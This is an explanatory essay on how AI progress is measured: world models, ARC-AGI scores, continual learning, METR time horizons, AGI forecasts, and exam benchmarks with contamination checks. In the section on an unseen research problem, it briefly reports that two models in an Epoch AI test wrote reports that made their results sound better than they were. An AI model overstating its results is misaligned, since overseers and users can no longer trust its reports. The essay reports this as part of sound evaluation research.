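The encoders can leave out whatever is unpredictable, so the features may record that a tree is there and ignore the leaves. In LeCun's full proposal, the predictor also receives an extra input that selects among possible futures, such as the ball's two directions. Training can fail if both encoders learn to output the same numbers for every video, which makes the error zero but the features useless. A common safeguard is to exclude the second encoder from gradient descent and set its weights to a slowly moving average of the first encoder's.

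To plan with such a model, a robot turns a picture of its goal into features, predicts the results of many possible actions and picks the sequence that should end closest to the goal. Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from only 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. In laboratories that were not in its training data, robot arms using the model picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts. This is good evidence that training on video reduces the practice a robot needs, though moving a cup across a table requires far less than general intelligence.

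LeCun's claim about the limits of text has proved less accurate. In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Indirect evidence in text was enough for them to learn this, as it was for Marcus and Davis's wallet example.

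### Learning a skill from a few examples

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Tenenbaum and two colleagues argued that machines should be able to learn from less data. One of their examples is Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A DeepMind network played it for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a person with about two hours of practice. A person can also switch goals at once, for instance to losing as quickly as possible, while the network would have had to train again. Lake and colleagues argue that people do better because they look for causes, build new ideas from parts of old ones, and already expect objects to persist and creatures to want things.

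In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence in terms of the speed of learning. Developers can make a system skilled at any one task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, so he wanted a measure that takes both into account.

Intelligence, on this definition, is how efficiently a system learns new skills. A system scores higher the wider the range of tasks it learns and the more they differ from anything it has met before, and lower the more built-in knowledge and experience it needs. For example, three programs might each learn to win 90% of their games at a new card game, one after 20 practice games, another after 20 million, and the third after 20 but with the winning strategy written in by its programmer. Only the first has shown much intelligence, although all three are equally skilled.

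*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that quick learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. That doubt seems right, since an old judge may learn a new card game slowly and still weigh evidence better than anyone.

Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1, to measure what he had defined. Every puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In the puzzle below, ■ is a grey cell and · a black one, and each output row is a single colour.

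| | Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | · · ■ | green | · · ■ | green | · · ■ |
| Middle row | · ■ · | yellow | · · ■ | green | ■ · · |
| Bottom row | ■ · · | red | · · ■ | green | · ■ · |

From the first example alone, the colour could depend on the height of the row, with green at the top, yellow in the middle and red at the bottom. The second example rules this out, since all its rows are green. Those rows all have a grey cell on the right. So a grey cell on the right means green, one in the middle means yellow and one on the left means red, and the answer for the new input is green, red, yellow. Two examples were enough to find this rule, and the next puzzle has a different one.

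### Scores on ARC-AGI

In 2024 Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on these puzzles and has since made two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 has puzzles with several interacting rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games played on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the aim. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with how many people need.

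The human figures below come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the games. The model scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Version | Time people need | Human result | OpenAI's GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 30 seconds | two people scored 97% and 98% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | about 5 minutes | at least two people solved each puzzle | 95.8% |
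| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | mostly a few minutes | people can finish every game | 100% |

The claim that people can finish every game means only that some people can finish each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one game that only two of 12 players completed. The best models therefore perform well above a typical player.

The leading models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out, but they improved very quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra was using fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It reports that it was wrong, and that once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

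The 100% depends on the software around the model. In the foundation's standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, while the more generous set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra falls from 100% to 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. According to The Decoder, an earlier OpenAI model scored 7.8% because the official software discarded its reasoning after every action. A person who forgot the game after every move would also do badly, so the higher figures seem the fairer comparison. The gap also shows that what a model learns about a game is stored in its notes and reasoning, not in its weights.

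Chollet was right that something had to change. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without extra reasoning still do poorly even on the 2019 puzzles, despite having grown vastly since then. Scores rose when models learned to reason at length before answering. Contest entrants also made progress with test-time training, in which a program briefly adjusts its weights on the examples in each puzzle, often after making more examples by rotating the grids and swapping the colours. This helped raise the best contest score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5% in 2024. The best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

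But Chollet's argument about skill gained through heavy training also applies to his own puzzles. The foundation believes that developers, intentionally or not, have trained models on huge numbers of similar tasks. In its working on ARC puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to the right colours, though nobody had told it the colour code or named the test. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that trained for about four hours, only on ARC puzzles, and can't do anything else. It solved 76% of the public 2019 test but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. A high score on the oldest version is thus poor evidence of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same worry about the whole series, which may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle.

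In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether models that solve a puzzle can use its rule in other ways. Someone who understands the rule in the puzzle above could also write it as a program, say which of five new pairs obey it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from green, red, yellow to the positions of the grey cells. Five models from the first half of 2026 scored 25 to 52 percentage points lower when they had to pass all five tests than when they only had to produce the usual answer. On 50 newly made puzzles, they passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time.

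These drops look worse than they are. A solver with a 90% chance of passing each test has only a 59% chance of passing all five, most of the models ran on low-effort settings, and nobody gave the five tests to ordinary people. Beger and colleagues also found that the models frequently contradicted rules they had stated correctly, which is harder to excuse.

ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency more narrowly than Chollet defines it. It counts the moves a model makes in a game, but not the trillions of tokens the model was trained on or the cost of its thinking. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run cost about $19,000. Even spread over a hundred games, that would be $190 a game, while the foundation paid human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

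In these runs, Astra built world models of the games while playing them. This counts against LeCun in particular, because Astra is a language model without any special architecture. Its notes used a shorthand of its own to record where objects were, how they moved and which actions to take in what order. When it could also run code, it wrote simulators of the games and checked their predictions against what happened. But the games are simple and fully predictable, so the same approach might not work in a busy kitchen. ARC Prize gives similar reasons for not calling Astra an AGI, and it plans to release a fourth version of its test in early 2027 that will test invention.

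### Learning that lasts

Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the world's best Go players. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton argue that AI has nearly used up what it can learn from human data, and that imitating people cannot take it far beyond human ability. They want agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years. The agents' rewards should come from measurable effects in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results, rather than from people's opinions of their answers. Language models that give health advice usually get no feedback on its results, but an agent of this kind would learn over a year which advice had worked for its user.

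Patel arrived at a similar view by trying to get models to do his office chores. His essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) compares the way people improve a chatbot's work, by rewriting its instructions, to teaching the saxophone without letting any student practise. A student plays one note and leaves, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the comments and tries. Nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the comments became.

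The obvious remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the model is in use, but new training can damage what the model learned earlier. If the apple program trains only on receipts from the shop across town, its weight moves from 3 to 4, and it gets the old shop's prices wrong. A large network can learn both shops' prices, but gradient descent changes whichever weights lower the error on the current examples, including some that older skills depend on. Researchers call the resulting loss of skills catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces it but requires more training. A company would also have to keep retesting a model that changed with each day's work.

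Patel put the problem to Amodei in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In thezvi's summary, Amodei answered that learning within a conversation falls somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning, and may be enough. thezvi adds, as a practical difficulty for Patel, that companies replace their models every couple of months, so anything a model learned on the job could be lost with it.

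History partly supports Amodei. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with him, recalls in *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* that in 2017 most people expected general intelligence to come from agents that started with no knowledge and learned by trial and error in harder and harder tasks. Those agents became superhuman at the games they trained on but remained useless at everything else. Agents became broadly useful only when developers built them on language models already trained on large amounts of text. Experience alone was not enough, though Sutton and Silver could answer that nobody has properly tested learning from experience over months or years in an agent that starts with a good pretrained model.

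Direct tests suggest that models are still weak at learning from experience. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve with practice by having them play a complicated board game repeatedly. Epoch AI found that the models struggled to improve.

### An unseen research problem

Inventing something new is hard for any learner because the examples to learn from don't exist yet. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* describes a test of this ability that Epoch AI ran in October 2026. Researchers had recently found a better way to train models, and Epoch AI asked two models that had not seen it to come up with a method as good. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the researchers' method did, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models wrote reports that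 made their results sound better than they were.

Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem, even though they already had information about the human method. This suggests that coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reached a similar result by a different method. Agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes this to a lack of creativity and judgement, and leaves open whether better training could supply them.

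Three research problems are a small sample, and the models in Epoch AI's main result already have successors. The results still need explaining, because in the same months AI settled some of the hardest problems in mathematics. One explanation, from *ARC-AGI-3*, is that reasoning models do well wherever they have broad knowledge of a field and an exact check on their answers. Machine learning experiments don't provide such a check. They cost money, give noisy results and, when they fail, may not show whether the idea or its execution was at fault. People cope with this by developing a feel for which ideas are worth trying over years of seeing ideas fail.

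### Longer tasks and moving bodies

Despite these weaknesses, models have become able to do much longer pieces of work. METR measures this with the time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues defined as the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time that skilled people need. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

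Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person a quarter of that time, or 6.75 hours.

In March 2025 the best time horizon was about 50 minutes, and it had been doubling every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

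In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unlike real work. A program can score them, no other people are involved and mistakes seldom have consequences. The human times also come from a small and unrepresentative group. METR accepts part of this, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do much worse when graders judge all of their work, not just whether it passes automatic tests. Witkin goes too far in saying that we learn almost nothing from the measure. Unrealistic tasks make it hard to know what a 27-hour time horizon would mean in an office, but they can't easily explain a rise from 50 minutes. METR's November report also finds progress on tasks that are hard to score.

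A programmer who spends 27 hours on a task usually has to learn an unfamiliar body of code. Models now manage this with notes and a long working text, so Patel's missing ability matters less than he expected for jobs of a few days. A year in a job is about 2,000 working hours, a little over six doublings from 27 hours, which would take less than two years at the current pace. Whether the trend continues that far depends partly on the disputed question of whether notes can replace practice. Over a year they may not, just as they would not for someone learning the saxophone.

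Language models are also being used for physical tasks, LeCun's area of focus. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis tested how well they could control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The same month, Google DeepMind announced that a real humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

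If text contained as little information about the physical world as LeCun says, a system trained mainly on text and pictures should hardly be able to move a body. He can fairly reply that a simulator is much tidier than a home, that a 39% failure rate would be intolerable in a real home, and that models made for robots learn from recordings of movement, as he recommends. The results are evidence against the claim that language models are a dead end for action, but they don't show that language models are the best approach.

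### A score for each component

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tries to measure which abilities AI still lacks. Its many authors include Bengio and Marcus, who disagree about most of the remedies. The paper scores AI on ten broad abilities taken from the psychological theory of human intelligence, with up to 10 points for each, so that 100% would match a well-educated adult.

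| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for the skills Gates asked about in 2023. It scored zero for storing new memories because what it learned in one conversation did not carry over to the next, which agrees with Patel's complaint. Later gains on ARC-AGI suggest that at least the score for on-the-spot reasoning is out of date.

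The total is less informative than the scores for each ability. Equal weights are a convention, and adding the scores lets strength in one ability make up for a gap in another. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, though a person who could not store memories could not hold down most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises definitions of this kind for leaving unclear whether doing well on set tasks is enough, or whether a general intelligence must also choose its own goals. The list of abilities is also open to question, because psychologists arrived at it by studying how people differ, and it could easily omit something that all people can do and machines cannot, such as getting better at a job.

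### Two forecasts

Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away. On 13 November, he said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, "possibly only a couple of months", as Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his forecast that AI in 2030 will be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

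Patel had long held that AI lacked continual learning, and the new forecast doesn't require today's models to have it. If AI becomes as good at research as the best people, it can look for a way to learn continually itself. There is some evidence that this has begun. METR's study of Anthropic attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Human researchers still direct the work there.

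Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI agents, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, he gave a 20% chance that a feedback loop in AI research would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for the automation of all work was 2040. He had explained his reasons to Patel in April 2025, in an interview titled *AGI is still 30 years away*. He thinks AI lacks a long list of abilities rather than a single invention, and that each ability it has already gained took much more computing power, new data and wide use in the economy. Researchers are only one of the things progress requires, he argued, so automating them would leave the others scarce. He compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion.

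The two forecasts are about different events, since AI could match every expert years before it took over all work. Patel and Erdil do disagree about whether AI research will follow the same course as mathematics. Patel's case is strongest for ideas that can be tested on a small model in an afternoon, and Erdil's for ideas that need a large training run or a year of use by real customers. Epoch AI's October result favours Erdil, but it comes from models that were already out of date, and GPT-5.6 Sol had also seemed incapable of solving ARC-AGI-3 two months before its successor nearly completed it.

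## What passing a test shows

People disagree about what it shows when a model passes an exam. Some take the pass as evidence of the ability the exam was meant to measure, and others as evidence only of skill at exams. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter take the second view in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). If a student does well in the bar exam, which most American lawyers have to pass before they can practise, we can reasonably expect a competent lawyer. If a language model does as well, they argue, we learn that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, but not that it understands the law or could counsel a nervous client.

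An exam samples a course, and 60 questions can represent a year's material quite well when the candidate is a person. A student who could answer 80% of everything the examiners might ask will usually score between 70% and 90% on 60 questions picked at random. A machine's score is a poor guide to how it would do on the rest of the course if the questions were in its training data or if a shortcut gives the answers away. The machine may also lack the everyday abilities that examiners can assume in people.

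Ernest Davis raised that last problem years before any machine passed. Davis (2014) points out in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* that exams leave out whatever all the candidates know, because there is no point in asking about it. Everyone knows, for instance, that a watermelon can't be folded to fit into a sandwich bag. In a practice paper for an American physics exam, he found that only 8 of the 75 questions drew on knowledge of the everyday world, mostly in minor ways. He could easily imagine a program that handled the equations of relativity but couldn't work out how things behave in an ordinary room.

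### School science

The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle still thought exams were worthwhile because they are easy to score and explain to the public, and their questions range from looking up a fact to reasoning about how people behave. From October 2015 to February 2016, it ran a contest, open to anyone, in answering multiple-choice science questions for American eighth-graders, who are about 13. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that 780 teams took part and 170 submitted a final program. The teams got 2,500 questions to train on. The final test mixed 2,583 real questions with more than 18,000 fake ones so that nobody could cheat by having people answer them all.

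Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. A program that searched Wikipedia for the question together with each option scored 40.7%. The winning entry scored 59.31%, and the next two were about a point behind.

All three winners relied mainly on searching text. One method, which the second-placed team used among others, was pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

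PMI(x, y) = log( p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) )

One question asks how the particles in a block of iron change when the block melts, and the correct answer is that they "move more rapidly". Suppose "melted" occurs in one passage in 1,000 and "rapidly" in one in 100. If the words were unrelated, both would occur in one passage in 100,000. If the program finds them together in one in 20,000, that is 5 times as often as chance predicts. The PMI, the natural logarithm of this ratio, is 1.6, which counts in favour of that option. If "mass" occurs with "melted" only as often as chance predicts, its PMI is 0. The program can therefore choose the correct answer from word counts, without any notion of a particle.

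The first-place winner, Chaim Linhart, estimated that search alone would have scored about 55%. Most of the rest came from exam-taking cues, such as the length of each answer and whether an option was of the "none of the above" kind. The method failed when several options were true statements. All three winners missed a question about what earthquakes tell scientists about the planet's history. One wrong option was that dinosaurs became extinct about 65 million years ago, which is true but unrelated to earthquakes. The winners agreed that a score above 80% would require deeper reasoning about meaning.

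Three years later the institute's own program, Aristo, scored 91.6% on eighth-grade questions from the Regents exams that New York State sets for its schools. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) describes eight solvers whose answers Aristo combined. Some searched text or measured word associations, and some reasoned over simple facts extracted from sentences. The two most important solvers used BERT and RoBERTa, language models pretrained on large amounts of text. Each scored one answer option at a time, using the question and relevant sentences found by a search. The institute had trained both models further on reading-comprehension questions and then on science questions.

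Clark and colleagues took the worry about exam skill seriously and ran several checks:

- On the eighth-grade exams of 2017 to 2019, which were not in their data, Aristo averaged 93.3%.
- A version that saw only the options, without the question, scored 38%, so the wording of the options gave away a little but not much.
- With four extra wrong options per question, chosen to fool it, the score dropped by about 10%.

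These checks are good evidence that Aristo had learned something about the subject. The larger caveat is that its "A" covered only part of the exam. Aristo could not read diagrams or write explanations, so Clark and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. With no credit for the rest, Aristo would have answered about 23% of the whole exam correctly, and the state requires 65%.

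Aristo also depended heavily on finding the right sentence. In 17 of 30 sampled mistakes, its search found no support for the correct answer. It found good support but still chose wrongly in only four. It once chose astronomical units over light years for the distance between solar systems, an error many people would make.

In 2011, a team under Noriko Arai at Japan's National Institute of Informatics had set itself the harder goal of building an AI that could win a place at the University of Tokyo, the country's most selective university. The Todai Robot, named after the university's short name in Japanese, was a collection of programs, one for each subject. By 2016 it scored better than about 80% of applicants on a mock national entrance exam, which was good enough for many other universities. The team then gave up on Tokyo because it saw no way to get the programs to understand what they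 read. In a 2017 talk, Arai described how the robot had written an essay on seventeenth-century maritime trade by selecting and joining sentences from textbooks and Wikipedia. The essay got a better mark than most students' essays.

Arai concluded that if a machine that understood nothing could beat most applicants, many applicants might not understand much either. She tested the reading of thousands of Japanese pupils and found that a large share could not reliably work out what a textbook sentence meant. People, too, can do well on exams because they are skilled at taking them, so a good mark was never completely reliable evidence of understanding.

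### Reading and pronouns

In January 2018 newspapers reported that machines could read better than people. The claim was based on scores on SQuAD, a benchmark that Stanford researchers had released in 2016, with more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia. Each answer is a phrase in the passage. People's answers exactly matched the official ones 82.3% of the time, while programs from Alibaba and Microsoft reached 82.4% and 82.7%.

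Alibaba's lead was about a dozen questions out of more than 9,000. The human figure was also rather low because a person who marked "in the spring of 1998" where the official answer was "spring of 1998" got no credit for an exact match. People were still ahead on the other official measure, which gives part marks for overlapping words.

Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford had already shown in 2017 that an irrelevant sentence worded like the question could mislead earlier programs of this kind. They added one such sentence to the end of each passage. One passage named John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The added sentence said that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had worn number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A program that had correctly answered "John Elway" now answered "Jeff Dean". Across 16 programs, the average score fell from 75% to 36%, while people's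 scores fell far less.

The programs had learned to find the sentence that looked most like the question and take a name from it, so their scores measured something much narrower than reading. This shortcut worked on SQuAD because the people who wrote the questions had the passage in front of them and tended to reuse its words, and because a passage seldom contained a similar sentence with a wrong answer.

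Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, had designed a test in 2011 to rule out such shortcuts. A Winograd schema, named after the AI researcher Terry Winograd, is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. A reader gets this right by knowing that a thing fits only inside something larger. Counting words hardly helps, since the two sentences differ only in their last word, and both trophies and suitcases can be big or small. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) records that a 2016 contest offered $25,000 to any program that reached 90%, and that the best program scored 58%.

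A language model can take this test by comparing two probabilities. The program replaces "it" with each candidate and checks which version the model finds more likely:

p("… because the trophy is too big") against p("… because the suitcase is too big")

In 2018 two researchers at Google got about 64% this way. The following year, further training of RoBERTa on similar sentences raised the score on the standard collection to 90%. Part of the gain came from word associations in some of the schemas. In one of them a tree crashes through a roof, and the owner has to get "it" removed or repaired. People often write about repairing roofs but hardly ever about repairing trees. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore collected 44,000 new problems and filtered out those with such associations. On the new set the best program of 2019 scored 79%, compared with 94% for people. GPT-4 reached 87.5%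 in 2023.

Davis, who had helped Levesque develop the challenge, warned in 2014 that there was no point in working on Winograd schemas specifically, because they are not a subject in themselves. He thought a program would pass once machines understood language well enough in general. RoBERTa passed before machines reached that level, after training on problems in the schemas' format. But the later rise in scores on the filtered problems came from general models, as he had expected.

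### The AP Biology challenge

When Bill Gates set OpenAI an exam in mid-2022, he wanted it to test more than recall. He explains in *The Age of AI has Begun* that he chose AP Biology because it requires critical thinking about biology as well as recall of facts. He also required the model to answer questions it had not been specifically trained for. He expected OpenAI to need two or three years.

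OpenAI's team showed him the result that September. Their model, an early version of GPT-4, answered 59 of the exam's 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and wrote answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave the paper a 5, the top grade. According to the College Board's *Exam Overview*, the multiple-choice section counts for half the marks, so nobody can get a 5 on that section alone. The board's *AP Biology Exam* results show that about 7% of students got a 5 in both 2018 and 2019.

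Afterwards the group asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its answer was probably better than most people in the room would have given. This was an informal test of what Riemer and Peter say exams miss, though writing comforting words falls well short of talking with the father.

The challenge was a better test than the earlier ones because it included written explanations, which are hard to produce by matching words, and because the model was not built specifically for biology. Aristo had not attempted written answers. But the challenge was a single exam, with one marker, at a demonstration that the developer had prepared. Gates asked for questions that were new to the model but does not describe how anyone checked, and many old AP papers and revision guides are online. OpenAI's technical report of March 2023 again reported a 5 for GPT-4, and a 4 for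 GPT-3.5. The first pass was therefore not a fluke, though these were also OpenAI's own tests.

### The bar exam

The same report's more famous claim was that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, scoring around the top 10% of candidates. Its score was 298 out of 400, comfortably above the pass mark. In 2024 Eric Martínez, then at MIT, examined the top-10% figure.

A percentile depends on who else sat the exam. American states hold it in July and February, and many February candidates failed in July. The 10% figure appeared to come from February results in Illinois, so the comparison was with an unusually weak group. Martínez estimated where the same score would rank among other candidates.

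| Compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | – |
| July candidates | about 68 | about 48 |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62 | about 42 |
| People who passed | about 48 | about 15 |

He also criticised the marking of the essays, because the markers had not followed the official guidelines.

Martínez did not dispute that GPT-4 had passed. The last row of his table, which compares GPT-4 only with people who passed, matters most to someone choosing a lawyer, because every practising lawyer has passed. In that group, GPT-4 was average overall and weak at writing, with its multiple-choice score making up for the essays. The essays are closer to what lawyers do, so the total score alone did not show the result most relevant to legal work.

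### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. Its effect on a score can be large. Suppose a model can work out 60% of an exam's questions and has memorised the answers to a quarter of them:

score = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70

It appears to be a 70% candidate and will score 60% on next year's paper.

A developer can search its training data for the test questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random stretches of 50 characters from each question and looked for exact matches. This method misses questions that somebody has translated or reworded. Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they rely on indirect tests.

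The cleanest check for contamination is an exam that people wrote after the model's training ended. Recht and colleagues did something similar with new photographs for ImageNet, and Clark and colleagues with newer Regents exams. In 2025 Mislav Balunović and colleagues at ETH Zurich set up MathArena, which gives models the problems from mathematics contests as soon as the organisers publish them. They found strong signs that models had seen problems from AIME 2024, the contest on which DeepSeek and others had reported their progress, and that this had inflated their scores. But the best models also did very well on hard contests held after their release, so real ability accounted for much of their score on AIME 2024.

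Another test changes the questions. In a 2025 study, Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model that reasons its way to a diagnosis should choose this option when the diagnosis isn't listed. On 68 questions, the accuracy of six models fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points, with the smallest drops among the reasoning models. Some of this loss is unrelated to memory, since people also dislike answering "none of the above".

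*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, September 2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 medical questions. The best models scored 94.7% on questions from the United States licensing exam, for which the human pass mark is 60%. When the models had to write free-text answers without seeing the answer choices, their average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

Lucky guesses explain only a little of that. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options otherwise, its score is:

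*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4 = 0.823, so *k* = 0.764

Removing the choices should then have lowered the score to about 76%. The models must have been getting much more help from the options, for instance by ruling out implausible ones or recognising an answer they couldn't have recalled, as students do. Some questions also become vague without their options, because a patient may have several reasonable next steps and only one is the official answer. So 50.9% probably understates the models' ability. The two largest drops were in Google's MedGemma models, which have special medical training. That fits the suspicion that such training partly teaches the exam's format.

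To look for memorised questions, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. A case about a 45-year-old with a particular rash should be nearly impossible to guess from four drug names, but the strongest models produced a recognisable version of one question in four. If their scores had depended on memory, they should have done worse on the questions they could not reconstruct, but their accuracy on those questions held up. The method is imperfect because distinctive options can suggest a question the model never saw, and a model may recognise a question it can't recite. Still, this result makes it hard to explain a 94.7% score by contamination.

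Errors in the answer key can also expose memorisation. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert questions on topics such as a Roman tombstone inscription and the tendons of a hummingbird, was meant to be too hard for AI when it appeared in early 2025. Its organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and by January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro led with 38.3%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible. If that rate held for a whole test, a physicist who answered every question correctly would score about 84%. A model that scored much higher would be reproducing the key's mistakes.

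Riemer and Peter, at the University of Sydney, argue that scores rose from 2.7% only because the models got better at the kinds of questions the exam contains. Developers do aim for high scores on such leaderboards. But the questions range from ancient scripts to anatomy to mathematics, and getting better at all of them at once is hard to distinguish from knowing more. Their advice that someone who needs a model for customer service should test it on customer service is still sound, because 41% of this exam is mathematics.

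### Olympiad problems and difficult patients

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a nearly ideal test for avoiding contamination, because its six problems are new each year and a committee tries to exclude familiar ones. The problems require full proofs instead of multiple-choice answers. In 2024 a Google system solved four of the six problems, taking two to three days. In 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

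In July 2026 AI models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 42 out of 42 at the maths olympiad. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and had to submit within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that it allowed no human help and that the olympiad's organisers graded the solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four other leading models and reported full marks for all of them.

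Memorised answers can't explain the models' success on olympiad problems. Sceptics can still make the narrower argument that skill at these problems need not carry over to other work. That argument has weakened for mathematics, since models went on to prove open conjectures within months, but it remains a serious one for jobs in which the problem isn't clearly stated in advance.

A medical licensing question gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results in one paragraph, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 tried to include this step. Its system, MAI-DxO, started with a short description of the complaint and had to request everything else. It used several copies of a language model, which played different roles and debated the possible diagnoses. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI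 Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* compares the system's results with those of generalist physicians, who could consult reference works.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult published cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The tests that the system ordered would have cost a half to a third as much as the physicians' choices.

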